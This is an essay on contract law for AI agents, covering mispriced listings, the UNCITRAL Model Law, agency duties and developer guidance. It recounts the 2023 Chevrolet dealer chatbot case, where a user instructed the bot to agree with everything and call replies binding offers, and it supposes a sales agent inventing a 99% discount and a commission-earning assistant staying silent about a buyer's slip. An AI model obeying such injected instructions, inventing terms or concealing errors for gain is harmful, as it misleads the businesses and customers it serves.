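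The argument's main examples are defamation and copyright, where AI systems may harm people who never agreed to deal with them. The argument is harder to apply to a mistaken price. In Singapore, a shopper who carelessly misses an obvious error keeps the bargain. Under an objective standard, a shopper whose AI agent misses the same error would lose the bargain, so the shopper has freedom at stake even though the agent does not.

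On the other hand, one reason to be lenient with shoppers is that they rarely have time to investigate every price. An AI agent can check a price in seconds at almost no cost, which is a good reason to expect more of agents, at least those that firms use to buy in bulk.

But a court would have to be careful about how far it raised the standard. An agent that could search a hundred shops might find something odd about many genuine bargains. If buyers were held to everything their agents could have looked up, they could never be sure that a cheap purchase would stand. It would be fairer to ask what an honest buyer would have concluded from the information the agent actually had.

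That is close to Mance's test, and it is easier to apply to an AI agent than to B2C2's software. Mance had to imagine a trader watching the exchange at midnight, but an agent that has just compared the $39.90 listing with six others at about $4,000 has already collected the facts. A judge can often see from the agent's records which pages it opened.

The best solution is probably to start by treating what the agent worked out as the firm's knowledge. If the record is missing or unclear, the court can infer that knowledge from what the agent had seen and what a reasonable buyer would have made of it. Singapore judges already do this with human buyers, so the same rule would apply whether people buy through an agent or for themselves. Since the firm controls the records, it seems fair to expect it to produce them and explain any gaps.

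Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, argues that existing contract law is flexible enough to deal with AI systems and their unexpected outputs without special rules. For mistaken prices, this seems largely right. A court would have to extend the rule about human agents by analogy, a fairly small step. But existing law doesn't guarantee that courts will take that step, as the split in *Quoine* shows.

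### When the seller uses AI too

So far the seller's mistake has been a human one. If an AI system set the $39.90 price, it is less clear that the seller made a mistake at all.

Giancaspro (2022), in *I, Contract*, distinguishes between a system's errors and its decisions. In one example, a smart coffee machine has been told to order only as much coffee as necessary, but it orders twice the usual amount because it predicts that its owner will be stressed over the holidays. Giancaspro thinks the owner would usually have to pay, because the owner gave the machine room to decide and took the risk that it would decide badly. Under the American Restatement, someone who goes ahead knowing that their knowledge is limited bears the risk of being wrong.

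The same distinction applies to prices. If the seller's system read $3,990 in the stock list and published $39.90, it failed to express the intended price, as a human typist might. If the system set the price at $39.90 because it wrongly predicted that the product would soon be worthless, the seller has made an unwise choice through its software and should normally be bound by it.

Giancaspro goes further and sees nothing improper in the other side benefiting from a decision that the system was always capable of making. This is persuasive when both parties have agreed to let the same system run their contract, but less so when a stranger finds a shop's website. The stranger has agreed to nothing about the shop's software, and a shop whose software can produce absurd prices has not necessarily accepted the risk of every one.

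The buyer usually can't tell which kind of mistake caused a listing's price, because a misread stock list and a bad prediction produce the same $39.90. If the buyer's agent concludes that the digits are misplaced but the seller's system chose the price deliberately, the contract should stand, because there was no slip for the agent to know about. Giancaspro suggests limiting in advance what such systems can do, for example by capping how much they can buy. A seller could similarly stop its system from publishing any price below a set minimum without a person's approval.

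## What do the rules on automated contracting say about errors?

Judges in the disputes so far had to adapt rules made for dealings between people. In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted rules written for software, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2024). The Model Law is a template for national legislation and has no legal force until a country enacts it. Its ten articles cover both deterministic programs and systems with less predictable output. Articles 7 and 8 deal with a system that does something its user did not want.

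### Whose action is it?

Article 7 attributes each action of an automated system to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, Article 7 attributes the action to whoever uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected.

UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the Model Law that the aim is to identify the person behind the output, because the system is a tool with no will of its own. The user need not know about each step the system takes. If several companies were involved in the system, a court would look for the person with the strongest link to the action. It could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. So if the firm's AI agent orders printers using a model that another company developed, the order is normally the firm's, though the firm may have a claim against the developer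 under other law.

Even if the order is attributed to the firm, it may not bind the firm, because Article 7 does not change the law of mistake. A letter from a clerk is likewise the firm's letter even if it contains the wrong price, but a court can still apply that law to it.

The drafters considered a rule for establishing what a party knew or intended when its system acted alone. One suggestion was to look at how the party had designed the system and the circumstances in which the party started using it, much as the majority did in *Quoine v B2C2*. The drafters dropped the idea because state of mind matters in national laws for many different reasons, and they preferred to let judges decide which factors to consider in each case. That caution is understandable, but it leaves open whether a firm knows what its AI agent has worked out.

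### When the other side can't rely on the action

Under article 8, when a party's system takes an action that the party could not reasonably have expected, the other party cannot rely on that action if it knew, or should have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

The first condition is objective. A court would ask what the user could reasonably have expected at the time, given the type of deal, the customs of the trade and any information the user had about the system. One view during the drafting was that an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or agreed only on fundamentally different terms, had they known about the action from the start.

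The second condition covers both actual and constructive knowledge, so a careless counterparty can lose the contract too. In this respect article 8 is closer to the American Restatement than to the Singapore rule.

Suppose the firm tells its agent to buy ten printers and a software fault makes it order 1,000. The firm could not reasonably have expected that. But companies sometimes order 1,000 printers, so the seller can hold the firm to the order unless something should have alerted the seller, such as the firm having ordered about ten every year. If both conditions hold, a court can find that there is no contract, or that there is a contract but it doesn't include a term that the system produced.

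Article 8 is wider than the law of mistake in that it applies whether the system had a programming fault, suffered outside interference or worked as its designers intended. So a court doesn't have to decide whether the mistake was about a term or about the facts behind it.

Article 8 is also narrower, because it does not protect a user who could reasonably have expected the error. Suppose a seller learns that its sales agent made up a discount last week, and leaves it running. If the agent makes up another one, the seller could reasonably have expected it and so cannot rely on article 8, even against a buyer who recognised the error. The hare-skin merchants in *Hartog* faced no such condition. The condition gives sellers a reason to fix faulty systems, but it seems too generous to a buyer who knew of the error. The second paragraph of article 8 reduces this problem by preserving existing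 law, so the seller could still argue mistake.

### Why article 8 is optional

The drafters put all of article 8 in square brackets and added a footnote offering it to countries that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. During the drafting, the prevailing view was that existing law could deal with such actions and that a special rule might interfere with basic principles of national contract law. Others thought some countries would find such a rule useful.

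Article 8 also departs from UNCITRAL's usual approach, which is to apply the same contract law whatever technology people use. A seller whose AI agent quoted the wrong price could use both article 8 and the law of mistake, but a seller whose clerk made the same error could use only the law of mistake. That difference is hard to justify in principle. It would matter more in Singapore than in the United States, where the rule on knowledge is already similar to article 8's.

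The parties can also contract out of article 8. An exchange could make every trade final or adopt rules for reversing erroneous trades, and either choice would override the article. This is sensible between firms that negotiate their terms. It is less attractive when one side writes the terms, because a marketplace could make every order by a buyer's agent final, and few buyers would notice the clause. The Model Law leaves consumer protection law in place, which may help shoppers but not small businesses.

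There is no sign yet that any country has enacted the Model Law. The overview that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September has no column for it, so a country could have enacted it without appearing there. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth has produced its own template for digital trade laws, which aims to help its members adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, including the Model Law.

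### Typing errors made to a machine

Article 8 doesn't cover a person who presses the wrong key while ordering from a website. Two older sets of rules do.

In the United States, the rule is in section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template for state legislation. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

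Suppose an employee who wants 10 printers types 100 on a seller's website, and the site takes the order without a confirmation page. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of such an error if the other side's system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also notify the seller promptly after learning of the error and make clear that they did not intend to be bound, as the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* provides. They must take reasonable steps to return anything they received and must not have used or benefited from it.

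Article 14 of the UN Electronic Communications Convention, which appears in *2005 Electronic Contracts Convention* (2005), has a similar rule. A person who makes an input error can withdraw the part of the message that contains it if the other side's system gave no chance to correct it. The person must give notice as soon as possible and must not have received any material benefit from the goods or services. An employer can use this right when its employee made the error. The Convention applies only when the parties have places of business in different countries. UNCITRAL lists 21 countries as parties to the Convention, including Singapore but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

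Neither rule depends on what the seller knew. A seller who had no reason to doubt the order for 100 printers can still lose the sale. But if the website had displayed "100 printers, $399,000" and asked the employee to confirm, neither rule would help the employee's firm, even if someone at the seller guessed the number was wrong. The firm would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

This makes sense because the website's owner can usually prevent such errors more easily than its customers can. It can add a single confirmation page that protects everyone who orders. The conditions about notice and benefit also limit what an innocent seller can lose.

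The table compares the three rules.

| | Model Law, article 8 | US Act, section 10 | UN Convention, article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A party's own system did something unexpected | A person made an error in dealing with another party's system | A person made an input error in dealing with another party's system |
| Must the other side have known? | It knew or should have known | No | No |
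| Does a chance to correct the error defeat the claim? | Not by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Must the mistaken party give notice? | Not under the article itself | Yes, promptly | Yes, as soon as possible |
| Can the parties contract out? | Yes | No | Yes |

The District of Columbia's version of the American rule, reproduced in Justia's *Section 28-4909*, explicitly bars contracting out of the right. A website therefore can't remove the right with a line in its terms and conditions, though it can add a confirmation page.

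Buyers can lose this protection by using an AI agent. If the employee types 100 by mistake in an instruction to the firm's own agent, the error happens before anyone deals with the seller's system. If the employee correctly types 10 but the agent orders 100, no human made an error on the seller's website. Article 8 might help in the second case, but only if the seller should have realised that the firm didn't expect the order.

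The rules also do little for a seller whose employee types $39.90 instead of $3,990 into its own website. Section 10 and article 14 cover errors a person makes when dealing with someone else's system, and the guide to the Model Law excludes human input errors from article 8. Under article 11 of the Convention, a website listing is normally only an invitation to make offers, so the seller can refuse an order if it notices the wrong price before its software accepts.

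### A discount that the seller's agent invented

Suppose the seller lets an AI agent answer customers' messages and tells it never to discount the list price of $3,990 by more than 10%. The agent tells the firm that it qualifies for a nonexistent 99% loyalty discount and accepts an order for ten printers at $39.90 each.

Article 7 attributes the offer and the acceptance to the seller, so the seller can't disown the promise by saying that the AI made it. Section 10 and article 14 don't help the seller either, because no person made an input error.

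Under article 8, it makes sense to ask whether the seller could reasonably have expected this kind of discount. The buyer could argue that the seller should have expected something like it, since everyone knows that language models sometimes make things up. But if that general knowledge were enough, article 8 would be almost useless for the unpredictable systems it was mainly written for. A seller that set a 10% limit and tested the agent has a good case, and a much stronger one than a seller that told its agent to close every sale, whatever the price.

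The size of the discount matters for the second condition. A buyer offered 99% off should realise that the seller didn't expect its agent to make such an offer. A buyer offered 15% off has no reason to think so, and can keep the discount even though the agent broke its instructions. A 50% discount is harder to judge, because sellers do reward loyal customers and the agent's explanation might make the offer believable.

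Without article 8, the seller would have to show that the invented discount was an error and not, in Giancaspro's terms, a bad decision by its system. That would be hard if the seller had let the agent set prices. Avoiding this problem is probably article 8's main practical advantage over existing law.

The buyer may also be using an AI agent, which might accept an offer before anybody at the firm sees it. The lack of a rule on state of mind then becomes a problem, because article 8 refers to what the other *party* knew. A court can still ask what the party should have known, and it could judge that by the information the agent had, as with a mistaken listing.

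### A car for one dollar

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, used the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked to buy a Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. The chatbot agreed and called this a legally binding offer. Bakke posted the exchange online and never got the car. No court ruled on the exchange, but it is a useful test of the rules.

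Article 7 does not clearly attribute a sale to the dealer. The test is who uses the system for the relevant purpose, and the dealer used the chatbot to answer questions, not to make sales. Some of the factors in the guide even point to Bakke, who controlled what the chatbot wrote and would have benefited from it. Still, it would be odd to treat the dealer's chatbot as the customer's. Customers need to know that a business is responsible for what its chatbot tells them, so it is better to attribute the reply to the dealer and then ask whether this customer can rely on it.

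The second condition of article 8 is easy to satisfy here, because Bakke had dictated the words himself and must have known that the dealer did not expect to sell a Tahoe for a dollar.

The first condition may be harder to meet now than it was in 2023, when a dealer could reasonably say that it had never imagined such a conversation. People now often trick chatbots, so a dealer should expect some visitors to try. If that meant the dealer could have expected the "sale", article 8 would stop protecting businesses against a trick once it became well known. A court could avoid this by distinguishing between expecting people to try and expecting the system to agree to the deal.

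The dealer would win under the ordinary law anyway because Bakke knew of the mistake, and in the United States it could also argue that he caused it. The Virginia farm case would not help Bakke, since nobody could reasonably have taken this sale seriously.

A customer who honestly asks for a better price and gets 20% off is in a much stronger position. That customer has tricked nobody and may have turned down another car because of the offer. A dealer that lets its chatbot negotiate prices should normally have to honour the discount.

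### Writing the rules into a contract

Firms that trade regularly don't have to wait for legislation. The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for European law, is preparing model terms for contracts between businesses in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute has not approved. In it, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, start from the rule that each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. They then offer four ways to deal with an "unexpected outcome":

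- The party using the system is not bound.
- That party can object promptly, and the two sides review the action and may agree that it should not bind anyone.
- That party is not bound and must promptly say so, but it can choose to accept the action instead.
- That party must promptly say that it doesn't wish to be bound, and stays bound if it fails to do so.

The parties can also choose what counts as unexpected. The draft's three definitions cover actions outside the contract's limits, actions the parties could not reasonably have expected, and actions that depart from the user's settings.

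None of the four options depends on what the other side knew. Suppose the seller has limited its agent to discounts of 10%, but the agent offers the firm 12%. The firm cannot tell that anything is wrong, so it would keep the discount under article 8. But if the contract combined the first option with the definition based on the user's settings, the seller could get out of the deal.

That is a big departure from the objective principle, but it can be fair between businesses that have agreed to it in advance. Each side's system will sometimes go wrong, and both can allow for the risk in their prices. But under the third option, a seller could wait a little to see whether printer prices rise or fall before deciding whether to cancel, limited only by the requirement of prompt notice. The second option may give little protection, because a party that has gained from the error can refuse to release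 the other. The fourth seems the most practical, because the counterparty soon learns whether it has a contract.

At their July 2026 meeting, UNCITRAL's members instructed the secretariat to cooperate with the institute on model terms, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026).

*Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure—and the Courts Are Coming*, a 2026 paper by Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman, argues more broadly for settling such questions in advance. McCormack is a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association, and Hoffman is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026). They argue that markets are unlikely to produce the necessary rules and procedures on their own, and that if the companies building AI agents do nothing, courts and regulators will apply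 doctrines designed for people, with expensive and unpredictable results. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, the association's summary of the paper, adds that ordinary online shopping became reliable partly because people were there to give consent and take responsibility.

McCormack's organisation resolves commercial disputes outside the courts, so it has an interest in companies agreeing on their own procedures. The law of mistake can already deal with an invented 99% discount or a one-dollar car. The argument is stronger when the dispute is about what happened. If the seller's and buyer's agents keep different records of a negotiation, or none at all, a judge may be unable to tell what either agent offered or what the buyer's agent had noticed about the price. Firms could prevent much of this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand on what their agents must record and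 how long to keep the records.

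## What does an agent owe a principal whose instruction is plainly a slip?

An agent that notices a slip in its instructions should do what the principal meant, if it knows what that was. If it doesn't know, it should normally ask. Roughly the same rule applies to human agents, although a bank usually has to pay exactly as its customer instructs.

These rules apply to AI agents only indirectly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. An AI agent can't owe duties or pay damages. If the firm in the printer example runs its own agent, it may have nobody else to blame when the agent orders 100 printers for an office of ten. If a technology company supplies the agent as a service, it might owe the firm something, but the Future of Privacy Forum's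 *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes a growing debate over whether agency law covers such services. The rules are still a good guide to what a competent and loyal buyer would do, and Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, has turned five of the duties into tests for AI negotiators.

### Authority depends on what the agent understands

A human agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said and done, that the principal wants it. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), if the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, taking into account the context and the agent's duty of loyalty.

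Suppose an employee writes "buy 100 printers, one for each of us" to a purchasing clerk who knows the office has ten people. If the clerk realises the firm wants ten, the clerk has no actual authority to buy 100. American contract law has a similar rule for a counterparty who knows what the other side means.

The clerk's duty depends on what the clerk understands at the time of the purchase. A clerk who gets the message on Monday and learns the size of the office on Tuesday can't justify Wednesday's order by what the message seemed to mean on Monday.

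The firm may still have to pay the seller for all 100, because a clerk without actual authority can have apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the seller reasonably believes the clerk may place the order and that belief comes from something the firm did, such as putting the clerk in charge of purchasing. The firm would then have to recover its loss from the clerk.

Section 8.11 of the Restatement also requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal about facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's task, unless this would breach a superior duty to someone else. The firm knows it has ten employees, but it doesn't know that it has requested 100 printers, because the person who typed the message believes it says ten. So the clerk should mention the error even when the right number is obvious.

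None of this lets an agent overrule a bad decision. Section 8.09 requires agents to comply with all lawful instructions. If the clerk thinks ten people could easily share two printers, the clerk can say so, but should buy ten if the firm insists.

### Orders with two possible meanings

The leading English case on unclear orders is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Leggatt (2023) restated the principle in the UK Supreme Court case *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, saying that an agent who acts on an honest and reasonable reading of an instruction does not breach the contract with the principal. This seems fair, because the principal chose the words and could have made them clearer.

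American courts adopted similar rules. *Kinnear v. Powell* (Counsel Stack), a New York case from 1893, cites *Ireland* for the point that a principal who gives ambiguous instructions can't disown what an agent did in good faith on a permissible reading of them. In *Talge Mahogany Co v Yeager Manufacturing Co* (Cetient), a company had authorised an agent to "sit in and plug for us" at a creditors' meeting, and a North Carolina court upheld the agent's good-faith reading of those words.

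The North Carolina court described the protected agent as one who "in fact is misled". A clerk who sees that "100" is probably an error has not been misled, and can't use the rule to excuse buying 100. The headnote to a decision from Ceylon, in NLR's *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (2016), likewise describes the problem as a difference between the agent's interpretation and what the principal intended. An agent who has correctly guessed what the principal intended doesn't have that problem.

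An agent who notices that an instruction is unclear may have to ask what it means. *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports, concerns a letter of credit, which is a bank's undertaking to pay a seller. Lord Justice Robert Goff said there that agents can understandably expect to act on their instructions without asking further. But if the ambiguity is obvious from the document, he said, it may well be right to have the principal clarify it first, "if time permits". He thought this was especially so with modern communications. An overseas agent in 1872 might have waited weeks for a reply. An AI agent can send a question immediately, although a person still has to answer it.

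The number 100 is not ambiguous in itself, so the closest case is *Hilton v Westminster Bank* (1926). A customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have suspected a mistake and asked. The House of Lords disagreed about whether the bank had been careless on those facts, but did not doubt that a bank must take care over such an instruction.

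An order for "100 printers, one for each of the ten of us" contradicts itself. If the order said only "100 printers", an agent would need to know something else about the firm to suspect an error. An AI agent with access to the staff list and past invoices may know a lot about the firm.

### A bank that did as it was told

*Philipp* is the best authority for simply following instructions. In 2018 a fraudster persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping the authorities investigate a fraud and had to move their savings to "safe accounts". She went to a Barclays branch twice and told the bank to send a total of £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each payment, and she confirmed both. The couple lost most of their life savings.

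Mrs Philipp argued that the bank should not have paid if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this. Leggatt said that a bank must promptly carry out a clear and valid payment instruction when the account has enough money, and that whether the payment is wise is not the bank's concern. A bank owes its customers reasonable care only where an instruction is unclear or leaves the bank a choice about how to carry it out, so this duty can't require a bank to disobey a clear instruction. Leggatt thought protecting people from this type of fraud was a matter for regulators and Parliament.

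Leggatt distinguished acts that someone really intends from acts they do not, so his reasoning does not give permission to carry out every typing error. Mrs Philipp really intended to make the payments, even though she did so because of a lie. A customer who types £70,000 instead of £7,000 does not intend the instruction they give, and neither does an employee who types 100 instead of 10.

But an instruction to send £70,000 looks clear to a bank that knows nothing about the bill the money is meant to pay. On Leggatt's approach, the bank has to ask only if something it can see puts the content or validity of the instruction in doubt, as the mismatched details might have done in *Hilton*. The same reasoning explains why a bank must check a company's payment if it has reasonable grounds to think that the employee who ordered it is stealing. The company has not authorised that payment, so asking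 is part of finding out what the customer's instruction is.

Payment law gives even less protection against the common slip of typing the wrong account number. Under regulation 90 of the UK's Payment Services Regulations, a bank that pays the account identified by the "unique identifier" in the order counts as having carried it out correctly, so the customer will find it hard to blame the bank for using the wrong number.

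Leggatt also discussed a broader test from an Australian case, *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales* (1978). The judge, McGarvie, gave the example of a carrier told to leave goods on a factory's loading platform. If the factory is on fire when the carrier arrives, it would be unreasonable to leave the goods there. McGarvie thought that a bank should likewise not carry out an instruction if a reasonable banker who knew what the bank knows would realize that the customer would not want it carried out.

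Leggatt did not decide whether this was right, but he pointed out that the test works only if the bank knows something the customer doesn't. Mrs Philipp knew how much she was sending, and where, so those facts gave the bank no reason to think she would change her mind. The test fits a slip much better, because the agent reading the message knows it contains 100 and the employee who typed it doesn't.

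Asking is also more useful when the principal has made a slip than when they have been deceived. Mrs Philipp confirmed her payments because she still believed the fraudster, but someone who is asked "Did you mean 100 printers? There are ten people in your office" will usually see the error at once.

### How far does *Philipp* apply to a purchasing agent?

A bank handles enormous numbers of payments, often without knowing what they are for, and its contract leaves it very little discretion. A purchasing agent that chooses the seller and compares prices has more discretion and usually more information. It would be odd if such an agent could use its judgment to save the firm $20 on a printer but had to ignore evidence that the firm was about to buy 90 printers too many. *Philipp* therefore gives weak support for literal obedience by a general-purpose AI agent, though it suits an agent that only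 makes payments.

Its warning about delay applies more widely. An agent that stops to think about a clear instruction may be in breach, even if its doubts are sensible. In a New Zealand case that Leggatt cited, a bank refused to make a payment because it believed it would be liable for assisting a breach of trust. The court held that a reasonable belief was no defence, and that the bank had failed to show it would actually have been liable.

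A contract can solve this problem. Barclays' terms let it refuse instructions that were not "complete or clear" or that it reasonably connected with fraud. Leggatt stressed that a right to refuse does not create a duty to refuse. A company that supplies purchasing agents could also reserve the right to pause an order that looks like a slip. If the customer wants to rely on the agent to check for slips, the contract should also specify when the agent must do so.

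### Obeying the slip or quietly correcting it

An agent that knows the firm wants ten printers and buys 100 anyway has ignored what its principal meant. A human clerk who did this could be liable for the firm's loss, and the number in the message would be no defence. The loss may be less than the $359,100 that the extra printers cost. If the firm can resell them at half price, it loses $179,550.

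Silently ordering ten is a smaller wrong, and it will often turn out well. If the agent knows that the firm meant ten, it has authority to buy ten. But it should still report the change. Otherwise the error might stay in a template that someone uses again next month. And if the agent is mistaken, perhaps because the firm has just hired 90 people who are not yet on the staff list, nobody will find out until ten boxes arrive.

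An agent may also be sure that a number is wrong without knowing the right one. The firm could have wanted 12 printers, including two spares. In *Ireland*, the agent was protected for an honest and reasonable reading. But an agent that sees more than one possible reading and picks one without asking is in a weaker position, at least if there was time to ask.

### Earning more because of the slip

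Suppose the company supplying the agent gets a 2% commission from sellers. It would earn $798 on ten printers and $7,980 on 100. The company would then have a reason to let the mistake through, and the firm would bear the cost.

A human agent normally needs the principal's permission to take such a commission. The American Law Institute requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, and section 8.02 bars the agent from acquiring a material benefit from a third party in connection with a transaction for the principal. The section doesn't require proof that the principal lost money or that the agent noticed a mistake. This is especially useful to the firm when the agent is software, because the firm would not have to show what the software had inferred about the number 100.

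The principal can consent to the commission. Under section 8.06, the agent must act in good faith and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover either a specific transaction or a type of transaction that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A clear notice that the company earns 2% on purchases would probably be enough for ordinary orders, but it is hard to read as consent to earn 2% on purchases that the agent recognises as mistakes. Showing a button marked "Confirm 100 printers" would not be enough either if the agent has noticed that the office has ten people and doesn't say so.

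A company could deny that it is the firm's agent, and many of these services use disclaimers. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all the responsibility on users. Removing the temptation would be simpler, for instance by charging a flat fee. Returning the commission when a customer sends goods back would also help, but only with errors that customers notice.

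The conflict is sharper when the seller owns the assistant. Section 8.03 bars an agent from dealing with its principal on behalf of an adverse party in a transaction connected with the agency, unless the principal consents. If a printer shop offers an assistant that promises to act for the customer, the shop is on both sides of the sale and would need the customer's consent. If the assistant asked the customer about the number, the shop could lose up to $359,100 in sales.

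If the assistant openly acts for the shop alone, it owes the customer no loyalty. But the employee who types 100 is then making a mistaken offer to a counterparty, so the rules on snapping up apply. If the assistant works out that the firm wants ten printers and a court treats that as the shop's knowledge, the shop can't enforce the sale of 100, just as Hartog could not enforce the price per pound. The American rule on input errors may also help the firm if the assistant gave the employee no chance to correct the number. So the shop gains little legally if the assistant stays quiet, though many customers will never discover what it noticed.

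### Execute, correct, ask or hold?

The agent should ask the employee who typed the message, if that employee is available. Five minutes of an employee's time costs perhaps $5, while the mistake could cost $179,550. But a firm whose agent places 200 orders a day would spend almost 17 hours a day answering questions if the agent asked about every order. People also stop reading questions when they get too many. So the agent should ask only when it sees some sign of an error, such as an order that conflicts with the number of staff.

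The choice is harder if nobody can answer until the next morning. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the firm wants ten printers and a 10% chance that it wants 100. If the agent orders tonight, the printers will arrive in time for the opening of a new office. If it orders in the morning, they will arrive a day late, and each missing printer will cost the firm $100. Unwanted printers can be resold at half price. In some cases, the seller lets the buyer cancel part of the order until noon for $200.

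Ordering 100 as a final sale costs $179,550 if the firm meant ten, which is 90% likely, so the expected cost is $161,595. Ordering ten costs nothing if the firm meant ten. If it meant 100, the other 90 printers arrive late, which costs $9,000, so the expected cost is $900. Waiting makes every printer late, which costs $1,000 if the firm meant ten and $10,000 if it meant 100, so the expected cost is $1,900. The table adds the cases where the printers are not urgent or the firm can cancel in time.

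| Situation | Order 100 | Order 10 and report it | Ask and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not urgent, final sale | $161,595 | $0 | $0 |
| Not urgent, can cancel | $180 | $0 | $0 |
| Urgent, final sale | $161,595 | $900 | $1,900 |
| Urgent, can cancel | $180 | $900 | $1,900 |

When the order isn't urgent, the agent should ask and wait, because the firm may have wanted a number other than ten. Ordering ten looks as cheap as asking only because the calculation leaves out that possibility.

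In the urgent case with a final sale, the agent should order ten, tell the firm at once, and ask about the other 90, because the firm can add to an order more easily than it can undo one. Ordering 100 would be the better choice only if the agent were at least about 95% sure that the firm wanted 100.

If the sale is urgent and the firm can cancel, ordering 100 appears to be best, at an average cost of only $180, provided somebody is certain to read the agent's message and cancel before noon. If there is more than about a 0.4% chance that nobody will, ordering ten is better. Offices miss messages much more often than that, so an agent should be reluctant to treat a right to cancel as a reason to carry out an order it thinks is wrong. It would be different if the agent could cancel the extra printers itself whenever it got no reply.

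The answer is different when the slip makes an order too small. If an office of 100 asks for ten printers, the agent can order ten immediately and ask whether the firm wants more, because carrying out the literal instruction does little harm. But if the instruction names the wrong payee, the agent should hold the whole payment, even if that causes some delay. Sending part of the money to a stranger first is no safer than sending all of it, and a payment may be impossible to recover.

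All of this depends on the agent noticing the error. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers already use confirmation prompts and limits on the size of purchases. A firm that never needs more than 20 printers at once can set a limit of 20, and the agent will then have to stop when asked for 100, even if it has never seen the staff list.

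## What are AI agents told to do about errors, and what do they do?

If no purchase limit stops a mistaken order, the outcome depends partly on how the agent's developer trained its model to treat apparent mistakes. Two leading developers publish the standards they aim for, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) in its constitution and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) in its Model Spec.

Both companies give their models a lot of guidance on interpreting users' requests. Neither appears to have a specific rule for mispriced listings, so an agent has to work out what it owes the seller from general principles about honesty and harm.

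### Reading past the literal words

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, and someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of what the person wants, given their larger goal and unstated standards.

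On this approach, Claude shouldn't buy 100 printers for an office of ten just because the message contains that number. In a similar software example from the constitution, a programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. An agent that notices a wrong quantity should likewise at least mention it.

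Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to let people make bad decisions. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way. The law is roughly the same for human agents, who should question a slip but carry out a lawful instruction even if they think it is unwise.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The revised Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

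The revision also warns models against going too far the other way. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI objects to a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

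This makes sense for an unwise purchase. It is less of an obstacle to correcting a slip, because the employee has already decided on ten printers and typed the wrong number. But an agent can't always tell a slip from a deliberate choice. A firm with ten staff might have decided to buy 100 printers and rent them out. That is unlikely, but it is a good reason to ask before changing the order.

The companies also define whom the model works for more broadly than the law does. Anthropic counts both the business that builds a product on Claude and the person using that product as Claude's principals. Suppose a printer shop runs a Claude assistant on its website, and a customer ordering printers types 100 by mistake. In law, the assistant may act for the shop alone. Under Anthropic's constitution, the customer is also a principal, so Claude should try to work out how many printers the customer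 wants, even if the shop would earn more from the larger order.

### When to ask

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version before the October revision, gives the most specific guidance on mistaken instructions. It tells the model to take special care if the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not" or giving contradictory information that suggests a typo, and to lean towards asking before it does anything potentially costly. An order for "100 printers, one for each of the ten of us" contains such a contradiction.

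The revised wording may differ, but Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Under the new version, models should still follow the letter and spirit of an instruction, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed.

OpenAI doesn't want constant questions either. Under the 2025 version, a model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking, and should first look for the missing information in files or on the web. So the firm's agent should open the staff list before asking how many people work there. OpenAI also recognised that people asked to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything automatically.

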